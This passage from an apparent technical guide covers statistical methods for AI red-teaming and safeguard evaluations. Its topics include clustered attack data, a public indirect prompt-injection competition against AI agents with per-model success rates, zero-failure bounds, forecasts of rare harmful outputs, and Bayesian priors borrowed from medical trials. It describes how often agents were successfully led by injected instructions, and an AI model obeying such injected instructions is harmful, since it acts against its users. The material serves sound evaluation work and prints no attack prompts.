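Suppose 40 attackers make 25 attempts each and *r* is 0.2. The effective sample size is 1,000 / 5.8, or about 172. If 10% of attempts succeed, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 independent attempts. If the same attackers made 250 attempts each, or 10,000 in total, the effective sample size would rise only to 197, and further attempts could never raise it above 40 / 0.2 = 200. Recruiting 40 more attackers to make 25 attempts each would double the original effective sample size.

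An analyst can estimate *r* by checking how much the attackers' success rates differ:

*r* = (*ms*² / (*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1) / (*m* − 1)

Here *p* is the overall success rate and *s*² is the variance of the individual attackers' rates. The estimate is rough when there are few attackers, but assuming a value can be worse, because clustering varies a lot between studies. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found that clustering made practically no difference to votes on Chatbot Arena, where people rarely vote on the same prompt. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) found that, in conversations between language models, allowing for clusters made some intervals about 1.5 times wider, which is equivalent to losing more than half of the sample.

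### A competition with 271,588 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 AI models. Excluding exact duplicates, they made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes.

Attack ideas were concentrated too. The researchers found that five groups of nearly identical attacks each worked in at least three scenarios. One participant contributed all 63 attacks in the largest group, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Three of the other four groups also came from one person each.

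The published intervals are very narrow. For agents that use software tools, the attack success rate is 4.82%, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%, about the width expected if every attempt were independent. When attackers make unequal numbers of attempts, *m* in the formula is the average number of attempts per attacker, weighted toward the attackers who made the most attempts. Here it is at least 4,200. Even a correlation of 0.01 between attempts by the same person would reduce the 271,588 attempts to an effective sample of at most 6,300. The interval around the overall success rate of 3.2% would widen from about ±0.07 percentage points to ±0.43.

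The overall rate also depends on the denominator. Participants saw the model's response to each attempt before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted 67,634. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The rate per attempt counts about 204,000 unjudged attempts as failures, which is probably right for most of them. The rate per submission would rise if participants became more selective about what they submitted, even if the models stayed the same. The rate can also be calculated per scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate per attempt, 0.5%, but at least one attack succeeded in 13 of its 37 scenarios, or 35%.

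Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as measures of security in real use, because participants spread their effort unevenly and had more information than most real attackers would. They are more confident in the models' ranking, partly because most models faced a similar number of participants (130 to 160).

That seems right for the large differences. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.5% of the time, 17 times the rate for Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers ran the same 2,679 previously successful attacks against both models, 45% succeeded against Gemini and 2.5% against Claude Opus. Of those attacks, 344 had originally succeeded against Gemini, but even if all 344 worked again, excluding them would only lower its rate to about 37%. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3% is much less certain, because a few skilled participants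 could account for it.

### Comparing two safeguards by attacker

The simplest way to handle clustering is to treat each attacker as one case. Suppose ten attackers each make 20 attempts against an old safeguard and 20 against a new one, with these invented results:

| Attacker | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes, old safeguard | 12 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
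| Successes, new safeguard | 4 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Reduction | 8 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The attack success rate falls from 15% to 10%. If the analyst treats the 400 attempts as independent, the Beta calculation gives a 93% probability that the new safeguard is better. The analyst should instead calculate the reduction in successful attacks for each attacker and apply the t-distribution to the ten reductions. The mean reduction is 1.0, with a standard error of 0.88, which gives a probability of 86%.

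Resampling works too, provided that the analyst draws whole attackers and not single attempts:

```
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng()
old = np.array([12, 8, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0])
new = np.array([4, 9, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0])
draws = rng.choice(old - new, size=(100000, 10)).sum(axis=1)
print((draws > 0).mean())
```

This prints about 0.87, close to the t-distribution result. Without attacker A, the t-distribution gives only 0.68, so the report should mention how much the result depends on one person.

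Pairing helps here too. If the two rows had come from two separate groups of ten people, the probability would be only 74%. The drawback is that attackers learn as they go, so half of them should start with the new safeguard.

With unequal numbers of attempts, or when scenarios also differ in difficulty, a model is more flexible:

log-odds of success = α + (β + *b*ᵢ)*x* + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ

Here *x* is 1 for the new safeguard and 0 for the old one, *u*ᵢ is the skill of attacker *i*, and *v*ⱼ is how easy scenario *j* is to break. The term *b*ᵢ lets the safeguard's effect vary between attackers. Without it, the safeguard would have the same effect on every attacker in the model, which would make the result look too certain. The analyst uses the fitted model to simulate new attackers' success rate under each safeguard, and reports how often the rate is lower under the new safeguard.

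No method works well with only a handful of clusters. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) resampled five datasets and got narrow intervals, but warns that the narrowness reflects how similar the datasets were and is not evidence of a large effective sample. Resampling five attackers from one security firm could also give intervals that are too narrow, because the attackers may be similar.

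### When two success rates are comparable

Even a perfect correction for clustering does not make a comparison between two different quantities valid. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates support conclusions about relative safety only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and measure those quantities accurately.

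Their main example of the first problem is a published comparison in which one attack method had a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The first method had 392 tries at each harmful request and counted as successful if any of them worked, while the second had only one try. If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%. The gap therefore doesn't show which method is better. The same problem arises if an evaluator gives attackers a day against the old safeguard and an hour against the new one.

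The second problem often comes from the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with a true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of errors on each. With 172 effective attempts per system, the Beta calculation would give a probability above 99% that one system is safer, although they are equally safe.

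This is a real danger in safeguard tests, because a safeguard often changes the style of the model's answers as well as their content. People can address it by checking a sample of the judge's decisions separately for each safeguard. The competition largely met the first condition, since participants attacked all the models on the same platform. But three models could not process images and faced only 29 of the 37 scenarios, so their overall rates are not strictly comparable with those of the others.

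Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that only tests whether a failure is possible. One confirmed success proves that it is, however many attempts it took.

### A campaign that finds nothing

If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. The bound is the success rate *p* at which all *n* attempts would fail with 5% probability, so it solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small, because ln(0.05) is about −3.

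*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench. The exact upper bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior gives practically the same bound, because the posterior, Beta(1, 521), has 95% of its probability below 0.57%. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight on rates near zero and lowers the bound to 0.37%.

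A bound of 0.57% can still leave a high risk from repeated attacks. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attacks is 99.7%.

Clustering further weakens the evidence from a campaign with no successes. If each of the 40 attackers in the earlier example fails all 25 attempts, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the success rate of 0.3% for 1,000 independent attempts and 1.7% for the effective 172. Kaur cautions that using an effective sample size in this formula is only an approximation, and recommends a model in which each cluster has its own success rate. With a correlation of 0.2, such a model gives a bound of about 0.9%. The correlation has to come from earlier campaigns, because a campaign with no successes contains no information about it. Treating each attacker as one trial gives a bound that doesn't require the correlation. With 40 failures in 40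 trials, up to 7.2% of similar attackers might succeed within 25 attempts.

Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 0.1%, which would be too high, or 0.05%, which would be acceptable. The likelihood ratio for a clean result on 520 prompts is

((1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005))⁵²⁰ = 0.77

so someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 44%. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, the ratio would be 0.07 and the probability would fall to 7%. The same test is therefore strong evidence about fairly common harms and weak evidence about rare ones.

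The test looks somewhat weaker than it is because the two rates differ only by a factor of two. But even if 0.1% were compared with a rate of zero, a clean result would lower the probability of the 0.1% rate only to 37%. An evaluator would need 4,602 prompts with no failures to shift the odds between 0.1% and 0.05% tenfold. Kaur bases the required shift on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, someone who starts at even odds needs a hundredfold shift, or 9,204 prompts with no failures.

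These figures assume roughly independent trials. Kaur argues that an expert who makes 100 attempts, each based on the last, has run one trial, not 100. One trial can still be very informative. If a campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, one failed campaign shifts the odds by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 prompts do in the 0.1% example. If it would break the acceptable model 85% of the time, its failure shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Evaluators can estimate the 90% figure by running the campaign on a model they know to be unsafe, but Kaur says they almost never report the result. Without that result, nobody can tell whether a campaign failed because the safeguard was good or because the attackers were weak.

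### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A count of zero successes leaves out the information in near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability *p* that each test prompt produces a harmful answer, even for prompts that have never produced one. They then use extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to predict the highest *p* in a much larger set of prompts.

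They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). Among the riskiest prompts, the share with a score above ψ, written *S*(ψ), often follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

The analyst fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To predict the worst of *n* prompts, the analyst sets *S* to 1/*n* and solves for the score:

ψ = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*

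In practice, each tenfold increase in prompts divides −log₁₀ *p* by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Then −log₁₀ *p* has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives 2.67 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, a forecast chance of 0.2%. Dividing once more gives 1.78 for the riskiest in 100,000, a forecast chance of 1.7%.

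In tests of requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% of forecasts were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. They extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and did not study attackers who adapt.

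No forecast based only on common prompts can detect a separate, rarer danger, so the method fails if the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt that will appear in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, built a test in which the most dangerous kind made up 0.32% of prompts. A random sample of 44 would miss it about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 would include it about 94% of the time. The method also underestimated the worst case for all eleven language models they tested on real toxic prompts from users. A curved tail can cause errors in either direction.

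Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the models to make their worst cases easier to forecast, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. The approach is promising, but it requires a large set of training prompts that includes the rare kind.

Clustering can also help a forecast succeed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts after randomly splitting 7,725 prompts into a test set and a simulated deployment. But the prompts were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, so a random split would put versions of nearly every request in both sets. Splitting by request would be a harder and fairer test.

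One way to make a test more representative is to use real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) replayed real conversations with a new model. This method predicted whether misbehaviour would become more or less common better than a set of deliberately challenging prompts did, but its estimates of the rates were no better on average than assuming the previous rates would continue. Real traffic also contains few examples of very rare events.

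*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour in stages. Each stage keeps the prompts that got the worst responses and generates similar ones. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages reach behaviour with a probability of about one in 1,000. The method can take as few as 200 evaluations and, unlike an ordinary search for failures, it gives a probability. But that probability applies to artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues say it does not estimate how often the behaviour will occur in real use.

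### A safeguard against one disaster

Some safeguards are worth having only because they might prevent a single catastrophe. For these safeguards, "probability of net benefit" can refer to at least three different numbers.

Suppose a disaster would cost 10,000 units and a new safeguard costs 10. If the safeguard works, it halves the chance of disaster, and otherwise it does nothing. The invented campaign with ten attackers gave an 86% probability that the safeguard lowers the attack success rate, and the analyst takes this as the probability that it works. The analyst's best guess is a 1% chance of disaster without the safeguard, with a 95% range from about 0.1% to 10%.

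A working safeguard is worth its cost if the chance of disaster is above 10 / (0.5 × 10,000), or 0.2%. If the analyst's uncertainty about that chance follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability that it is above 0.2% is 92%. The probability that the safeguard's expected benefit exceeds its cost is therefore 0.86 × 0.92, or 79%. But the probability that it will prevent a disaster is about 0.8%, because the disaster probably won't happen even without the safeguard.

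The 79% is the closest to the definition of net benefit used so far, since it compares average harm avoided with cost. The 0.8% is the chance that anyone will see a net benefit from the safeguard. A low value is not an argument against the safeguard, since fire insurance can be worth buying even though most people who buy it never have a fire. The people deciding whether to use the safeguard have to judge how to weigh such a rare benefit against a certain cost.

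The campaign supports only the 86%, and only if real attackers resemble the ones who took part. The chance of disaster is the analyst's judgement, and more red teaming of the same kind would barely improve that estimate. A report should therefore give the 86% as the campaign's result and state separately that the safeguard, if it works, is worth using when the chance of disaster is above 0.2%. Readers who disagree with the analyst about that chance can then reach their own conclusion.

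## Choose the prior, the threshold and the analysis in advance

Most of the probabilities so far start from a flat or uniform prior. In a small evaluation, such a prior usually makes the result too confident, even though it looks neutral. An analyst can also change the probability a lot by picking the prior, the outcome or the threshold after seeing the data, so these choices belong in a plan written beforehand.

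### What a flat prior assumes

For the invented safeguard with twelve scenarios, a flat prior makes an average net benefit between 100 and 200 a hundred times as plausible as one between 0 and 1. Hardly anyone would believe that before testing a safeguard. When a noisy test produces a large average, a flat prior leads readers to attribute too little of it to luck.

A sceptical prior is centred on zero and gives large effects little probability. Let *x* be the estimate, *s* its standard error and τ the standard deviation of a bell-shaped sceptical prior. The posterior is then a bell curve with

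mean = *kx* and standard deviation = *s*√*k*, where *k* = τ² / (τ² + *s*²)

and the probability of net benefit is

Pr(Δ > 0) = Φ(√*k* × *x*/*s*)

This is the pooling formula from the Active Site example, with zero in place of the average of the other tasks. The safeguard's estimated net benefit is 3.0, with a standard error of 3.4. Under a flat prior, *k* is 1 and the probability of net benefit is 81%, one percentage point higher than with the t-distribution. With τ = 2, *k* is 0.26, the estimate shrinks to 0.8 and the probability falls to 67%.

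A τ of 2 means being 95% sure beforehand that the average lies between about −4 and 4. That seems reasonable for a safeguard with modest effects in most scenarios. It would be a bad prior for a safeguard that prevents a loss of 400 in one scenario out of twenty, because the true average would then be about 20. For a safeguard against rare disasters, the sceptical prior belongs in the two-part model. The bell curve also fits the twelve scores poorly, so the 81% and the 67% only illustrate the effect of the prior.

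### What thousands of medical trials show

Medicine has enough trials to check how far a flat prior misleads. The basic problem is the winner's curse, meaning that when a small study looks impressive, luck has usually helped. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulation by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin of a study with a 6% chance of detecting the true effect. Statistically significant results from such a study overestimated the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average and had the wrong sign 24% of the time.

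Real trials are better than that, but by less than one might hope. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) took one result from each of 23,747 randomised trials in the Cochrane database, which collects systematic reviews of health care. They divided each estimate by its standard error. This ratio is the true effect in standard errors (the signal-to-noise ratio) plus random noise with a variance of 1. Subtracting that noise from the spread of the observed ratios therefore gives the distribution of the true signal-to-noise ratios, even though nobody knows the true effect in any single trial.

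The median true effect was only 0.84 standard errors. Half of the trials had at most a 13% chance of detecting the true effect, although most trials are designed for 80% or 90%. Planners calculate the sample size for the benefit they hope for, which most treatments don't deliver, and van Zwet and colleagues don't blame them for this. A result that just reaches significance typically overestimates the true effect by a factor of 1.7. In a later analysis of 23,551 Cochrane trials, *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (2023), van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues add that non-significant results often correspond to important effects.

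Their remedy is to use the distribution of signal-to-noise ratios as the prior. The shrunken estimate is

*s* × (the average true signal-to-noise ratio among trials with the same *x*/*s*)

*A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (van Zwet and Gelman, 2020), a companion paper, applies the method to two narrower collections: 86 replications of psychology studies and 178 placebo-controlled phase 3 drug trials. For a result 1.96 standard errors above zero, the chance that the true effect has the opposite sign is 2.5% under a flat prior, about 3% among the phase 3 trials, about 7% under the published Cochrane distribution, and about 9% among the psychology replications.

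The safeguard's result is only 0.88 standard errors above zero, and these priors change it as follows:

| Prior | Estimated average net benefit | Probability that it is above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 3.0 | 81% |
| Phase 3 drug trials | 2.6 | 79% |
| All Cochrane trials | 1.7 | 74% |
| Psychology replications | 1.4 | 72% |
| Sceptical, standard deviation of 2 | 0.8 | 67% |

The prior changes the estimated benefit more than it changes the probability. Even the Cochrane prior, which lowers the probability by only seven percentage points, nearly halves the estimated benefit. A report that gives a shrunken probability next to an unshrunken average is therefore inconsistent.

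The Cochrane results might understate the problem if disappointing trials go unpublished. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025) addressed selective reporting in *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, using 326,060 results from medical abstracts. They assumed that once a result is clearly significant, its size no longer affects whether it is reported, and they used only those results to estimate the full distribution. They estimate that significant results were at least six times as likely as non-significant ones to appear in an abstract.

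Chen and colleagues discuss a trial in which a treatment to remove resistant bacteria reduced the hazard of infection by 30% (95% interval 4% to 48%). A flat prior gives a 98.7% probability that the treatment helps. Chen and colleagues estimate that probability at between 90.7% and 97.5%, and shrink the estimated reduction to about 20%. They also estimate that an exact repeat of the trial would have only about a one-in-three chance of being significant in the same direction. We can therefore be fairly confident that the treatment helps, but much less confident about the size of the effect or whether the result would replicate.

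### How far medicine can inform AI evaluations

*Bayesians moving from defense to offense* (2023), a blog post about the second Cochrane study, quotes the view that it is now "kind of irresponsible" to ignore thousands of earlier trials. This argument is strong for a medical trial but weaker for a test of an AI safeguard, because the method assumes that the new study is exchangeable with those in the collection.

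The right prior for a small AI safety evaluation may differ from the medical ones for several reasons. Medical researchers choose the sample size to match the effect they hope to find, while the size of a small AI evaluation often depends on the budget and the number of available experts. That probably lowers the signal-to-noise ratio, which would call for more shrinkage. Ferguson likewise suggests that small exploratory trials may deserve a more sceptical prior than large confirmatory ones. But some safeguards have large effects, which would call for less shrinkage. The medical priors also treat benefit and harm as equally likely, because the direction of a comparison between two treatments is often arbitrary. Developers, by contrast, build a safeguard to help, although its costs could still make the net benefit negative.

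Sample size is another obstacle. Van Zwet and colleagues consider their bell-curve assumption appropriate for samples of about 60 or more, and many of the evaluations discussed here are smaller. Their prior also depends on the standard error. For the twelve scenarios, it implies that half of all true effects are smaller than 2.9. If the evaluator had planned 48 scenarios, the standard error would have been about half as large, and the prior would have implied that half are smaller than 1.4. But the safeguard's true effect doesn't depend on the number of scenarios tested. Van Zwet and Gelman acknowledge that the prior's dependence on the standard error breaks the rules of Bayesian updating, and defend the prior as a better default than a flat one.

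The medical priors therefore seem most useful as a benchmark. Van Zwet and colleagues suggest that someone with good grounds for optimism can treat the shrunken result as a lower bound, and someone with grounds for pessimism can treat it as an upper bound. For the safeguard, the shrunken result is 74%.

A collection of past AI evaluations would be better if it included the disappointing ones. van Zwet and Gelman recommend replications and registered studies as sources because selective publication affects them less. Ferguson explains that if a prior matched the true effects in a field, at most about 5% of the studies that report a 95% probability of an important effect would be wrong, but a flat prior does not guarantee this.

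### The smallest effect that matters

The prior matters even more when the question is whether the effect is large enough to act on. With δ as the smallest effect that matters, the formula becomes

Pr(Δ > δ) = Φ((*kx* − δ) / (*s*√*k*))

If δ is 2 for the invented safeguard, the probability is 62% with the flat prior and 24% with the sceptical prior. The same change of prior lowered the probability of any benefit only from 81% to 67%.

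The analyst can set δ by asking how large a benefit would justify the burdens that the score leaves out, such as the staff time needed to install and maintain the safeguard. The people who bear those burdens should have a say. Efthimiou and colleagues took their 20% threshold for cancer drugs from a recommendation by the American Society of Clinical Oncology, but call it largely arbitrary because the right value varies with the treatment and sometimes with the patient.

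*The statistical interpretation of pilot trials* (Lee, Whitehead and colleagues, 2014) uses the first 40 patients from a trial of special clinics for leg ulcers as an example pilot. The outcome was a general health score from 0 to 100 after three months, and 31 patients had complete data. Those who attended the clinics scored 12.8 points higher on average than those treated at home, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 26.6. The smallest difference that mattered was 5 points, and a full trial would go ahead if there was at least a 75% probability that the true difference exceeded this.

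| Prior | Prior mean and 90% range | Probability of exceeding 5 points | Meets the 75% rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-informative | None | 88% | Yes |
| Pessimistic | 4 (−1 to 9) | 58% | No |
| Optimistic | 7 (4 to 10) | 91% | Yes |

The decision depends on the prior. The optimistic prior meets the rule before any data are collected, because it already gives an 86% probability that the difference exceeds 5 points. Even the pessimistic prior gives a 91% probability of at least some benefit before the pilot begins. Moving its centre from 4 to zero, with the same spread, would lower the final probability from 58% to 16%. An analyst can catch both problems by calculating the success criterion from the prior alone.

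In the full trial, the difference at twelve months was only 3.3 points (−4.1 to 10.8). The pilot's result may have been due to chance, or the clinics may have produced a benefit that faded after three months. Lee and colleagues leave both possibilities open and recommend caution with Bayesian methods in pilots because the data are too few to outweigh the prior.

The 2026 reanalysis by Efthimiou and colleagues shows what a threshold adds in larger trials. In a leukaemia trial comparing blinatumomab with chemotherapy, the hazard of relapse or death was 30% lower with blinatumomab, but the 95% interval ran from a 53% reduction to a 3% increase, so the result was not significant. With a flat prior, the probability of some benefit was 96%, and the probability of a reduction of at least 20% was 74%. The colorectal cancer trial described earlier was significant but had only an 8% probability of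 reaching the same threshold, so ranking the two results by significance alone would have put them in the wrong order.

They also recalculated 169 non-significant outcomes from 130 trials published in leading medical journals. The probability that the treatment was better exceeded 90% in 26 outcomes (15%) and 95% in 12 (7%). If none of the treatments had any effect, about 8% of non-significant results would still exceed 90% by chance, and about 3% would exceed 95%. High probabilities were therefore more common than chance alone would produce, but chance could explain a good part of the 15%.

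Adding a sceptical prior changed little, because the trials provided much more information than the prior did. Among the 113 outcomes measured as ratios, the number with a probability above 90% fell from 23 to 20. The prior gave a 95% probability that the true ratio was between 0.41 and 2.42. It lowers the leukaemia trial's 96% by about one percentage point. But for the first-attempt results of the Los Alamos pilot, which had five people per group, the same prior on the odds ratio would lower the probability that AI helped from 89% to about 64%.

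### What to fix before the first result

A plan should state the outcome, the model, the prior, the threshold and the stopping rule. For a larger test of the invented safeguard, it might read:

The outcome is the average net benefit, with *w* = 0.5, over 60 scenarios drawn at random from last year's incident reports. The model is a bell curve for the average, and its sceptical prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2. The safeguard passes if the probability that the average exceeds 2 is more than 75%. The evaluator will analyse the results once, after all 60 scenarios. If removing one scenario moves the probability of net benefit across 50%, the evaluator will report the break-even share instead of a single probability.

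Without a stopping rule, an evaluator can keep adding scenarios until the result looks good. Suppose a safeguard has no effect on average and the evaluator stops as soon as the probability of net benefit exceeds 95%, using a flat prior. This code compares one analysis after 50 scores with an analysis after every ten:

```
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng()
scores = rng.normal(size=(100000, 50))
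z = scores.cumsum(axis=1) / np.sqrt(np.arange(1, 51))
looks = z[:, [9, 19, 29, 39, 49]]
print((looks[:, -1] > 1.645).mean())
print((looks > 1.645).any(axis=1).mean())
```

It prints about 0.05 and 0.13. Every look is another chance for luck to push the result over the threshold, and ten looks would raise the figure to about 17%. Testing several outcomes is worse because they can be less closely related than successive looks at the same data. If there are no true effects, the chance that at least one outcome shows a probability of benefit above 95% is 23% with five independent outcomes and 40% with ten. An unplanned model adds another chance of a false positive, which is one reason to keep the pooled analysis in the Active Site trial secondary.

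Looking early does no harm if the prior accurately describes how often safeguards help and by how much. In that case, at least 95% of the safeguards that reach a 95% probability really do help, however often the evaluator looked. Many Bayesians would defend looking early because a posterior probability depends only on the data and the prior, but the 95% guarantee fails with a flat prior, which doesn't describe any real collection of safeguards. Analysts most often rely on the guarantee when they use a flat prior.

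A sceptical prior gives some protection against false alarms from repeated looks. If its standard deviation equals the standard error expected after all 50 scores, the chance of a false alarm over the five looks is at most about 2%. For the probability of net benefit to reach 95%, the estimate then has to be about four standard errors above zero at the first look and about 2.3 at the last. The evaluator will therefore also miss more safeguards that do help.

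### The FDA's draft guidance

Drug regulators have faced the same problems with much more at stake. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, which explains how companies can use Bayesian results as the main evidence for a drug. It is still a draft, labelled "Not for implementation" on FDA's web page, and its recommendations are not binding even on drug companies, but its advice fits AI evaluations well.

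The typical success criterion is

Pr(*d* > *a*) > *c*

where *d* is the size of the effect, *a* is the smallest effect that counts as beneficial and *c* is the required probability. The company has to justify both *a* and *c* in advance. It also has to give a criterion for every interim analysis that could stop the trial early, and for every main and key secondary outcome analysed in this way.

FDA describes three ways to choose *a* and *c*. The company can set *a* to zero and adjust *c* until a drug with no effect would pass at most 2.5% of the time. If the prior accurately summarizes earlier evidence, the company can interpret the probability directly and ask whether, say, a 2% chance that the drug is ineffective is small enough. Or it can weigh the drug's risks and the consequences of a wrong decision.

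The first approach usually requires simulation. The analyst simulates many trials with no true effect, analyses each one as planned and counts how often the result meets the criterion. Repeating this with a real effect shows how often the trial would detect it. For a trial as small as the Los Alamos pilot, the analyst can calculate these rates exactly. Suppose the criterion is a probability above 95%, using uniform priors, that AI raises the success rate. If both groups have a true success rate of 40%, the trial meets the criterion about 5% of the time. If the true rates are 60% with AI and 20% without it, the trial meets the criterion 38% of the time.

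Those two figures can also be used to calculate the probability that a positive conclusion is correct, a measure FDA recommends for trials that don't aim at a fixed error rate. If half of such trials study an AI system with the 60% and 20% rates and the other half study one with no effect, 88% of the positive conclusions are correct, although every trial that reaches one reports a probability of net benefit above 95%. If only one in five trials studies a system with an effect, 65% are correct.

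The guidance distinguishes the analysis prior, which is used in the final calculation, from design priors, which describe the effects that the simulated trials might be studying. FDA also wants companies to try pessimistic design priors, and notes that the choice of analysis prior matters most when the sample is small.

*Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) reports that the statistician Frank Harrell objects to the emphasis on error rates. He argues that decision-makers need the probability that a drug works, and that tying it to long-run error rates confuses matters. This objection is persuasive when the prior is well founded, but small AI evaluations rarely have such a prior. Simulating the error rate therefore seems worth the modest effort, even if the evaluator doesn't use it to set the threshold.

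### Can the analyst choose the answer?

The main objection to this method is that an analyst can choose a prior that gives the answer they want. In the leg ulcer pilot, changing the prior reversed the decision, so the worry is justified for small samples.

A prior based on evidence can still be too optimistic. *Perioperative haemodynamic therapy for major gastrointestinal surgery* (Ryan, Harrison and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed a trial of 734 surgical patients in which 36.6% of the treated group had complications or died, compared with 43.4% of the control group (P = 0.07). A flat prior gave a 96.9% probability that the treatment was better. A prior based on 21 earlier studies raised this to 99.5%, and raised the probability of a relevant difference (at least 10% in relative risk) from 76% to 91%. But most of the earlier studies were small, and Ryan and colleagues concluded that the prior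 for the treated group had been too optimistic, possibly because of publication bias. If small studies overestimate a benefit by chance, a prior built from them will inflate the next estimate too.

Avoiding priors doesn't remove the need for judgement, however. Ji points out that researchers running conventional trials also rely on prior beliefs, such as the effect they expect when they calculate the sample size, but leave them out of the final analysis. Stating a prior at least lets critics dispute it.

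The best reply is to show the result under several priors chosen in advance, including one that a doubter would accept. Sometimes they all lead to much the same conclusion. Efthimiou and colleagues reanalysed a trial of early blood-thinning treatment after a stroke, which many doctors feared would cause bleeding in the brain. Starting from a prior in which early treatment raised the risk of bleeding by one percentage point, they found only a 7% probability that the increase was half a point or more. That probability was 2.4% under a flat prior and 0.2% under an enthusiastic one.

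When the priors disagree, the analyst can calculate which prior would reverse the conclusion. Suppose the criterion is a probability of net benefit of at least *c*, and *q* is the point on the standard bell curve with a proportion *c* below it. For *c* above 50%, a sceptical prior centred on zero meets the criterion only if its standard deviation is at least

τ = *sq* / √((*x*/*s*)² − *q*²)

For the twelve scenarios and a criterion of 75%, *q* is 0.67 and τ is about 4.0. The safeguard therefore passes only if an average benefit or harm of 4 would have been unsurprising before the evaluation. If the criterion were 90%, no prior of this kind would be wide enough, because even a flat prior gives only 81%.

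Because the observed average is positive, no prior centred on zero can bring the probability of a net benefit below 50%. Only a prior that leans towards harm can do so. With a standard deviation of 2, its centre would have to be below about −1.0, which means giving the safeguard less than a 30% chance of a net benefit before the test.

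## Use the probability in a decision

A safeguard can have a 95% probability of net benefit and still be a bad idea. Suppose there is a 95% probability that a safeguard gains 1 unit a month on average, and a 5% probability that it loses 100 units a month because it also blocks emergency requests. Its expected net benefit, which weights each possibility by its probability, is

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05

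The gain is 19 times as likely as the loss, so the safeguard is worth having only if the loss would be less than 19 times as large as the gain.

An option can also have a low probability of net benefit but a positive expected net benefit. Suppose there is a 95% probability that a backup monitor merely duplicates the existing monitor and wastes 1 unit a month, and a 5% probability that the existing monitor has an undiscovered flaw, in which case the backup saves 100 units a month. The backup's probability of net benefit is only 5%, but its expected net benefit is +4.05 units a month.

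If the posterior is a symmetric bell curve, the probability of net benefit is above 50% exactly when the expected value is positive. This may not hold when the possible gains and losses are lopsided, which is common for safeguards against rare disasters.

### The case for deciding on expected value

Health economists have worked on this problem for decades, because health services have to compare treatments that differ in both cost and effect. They convert both to money:

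net benefit = λ × ΔE − ΔC
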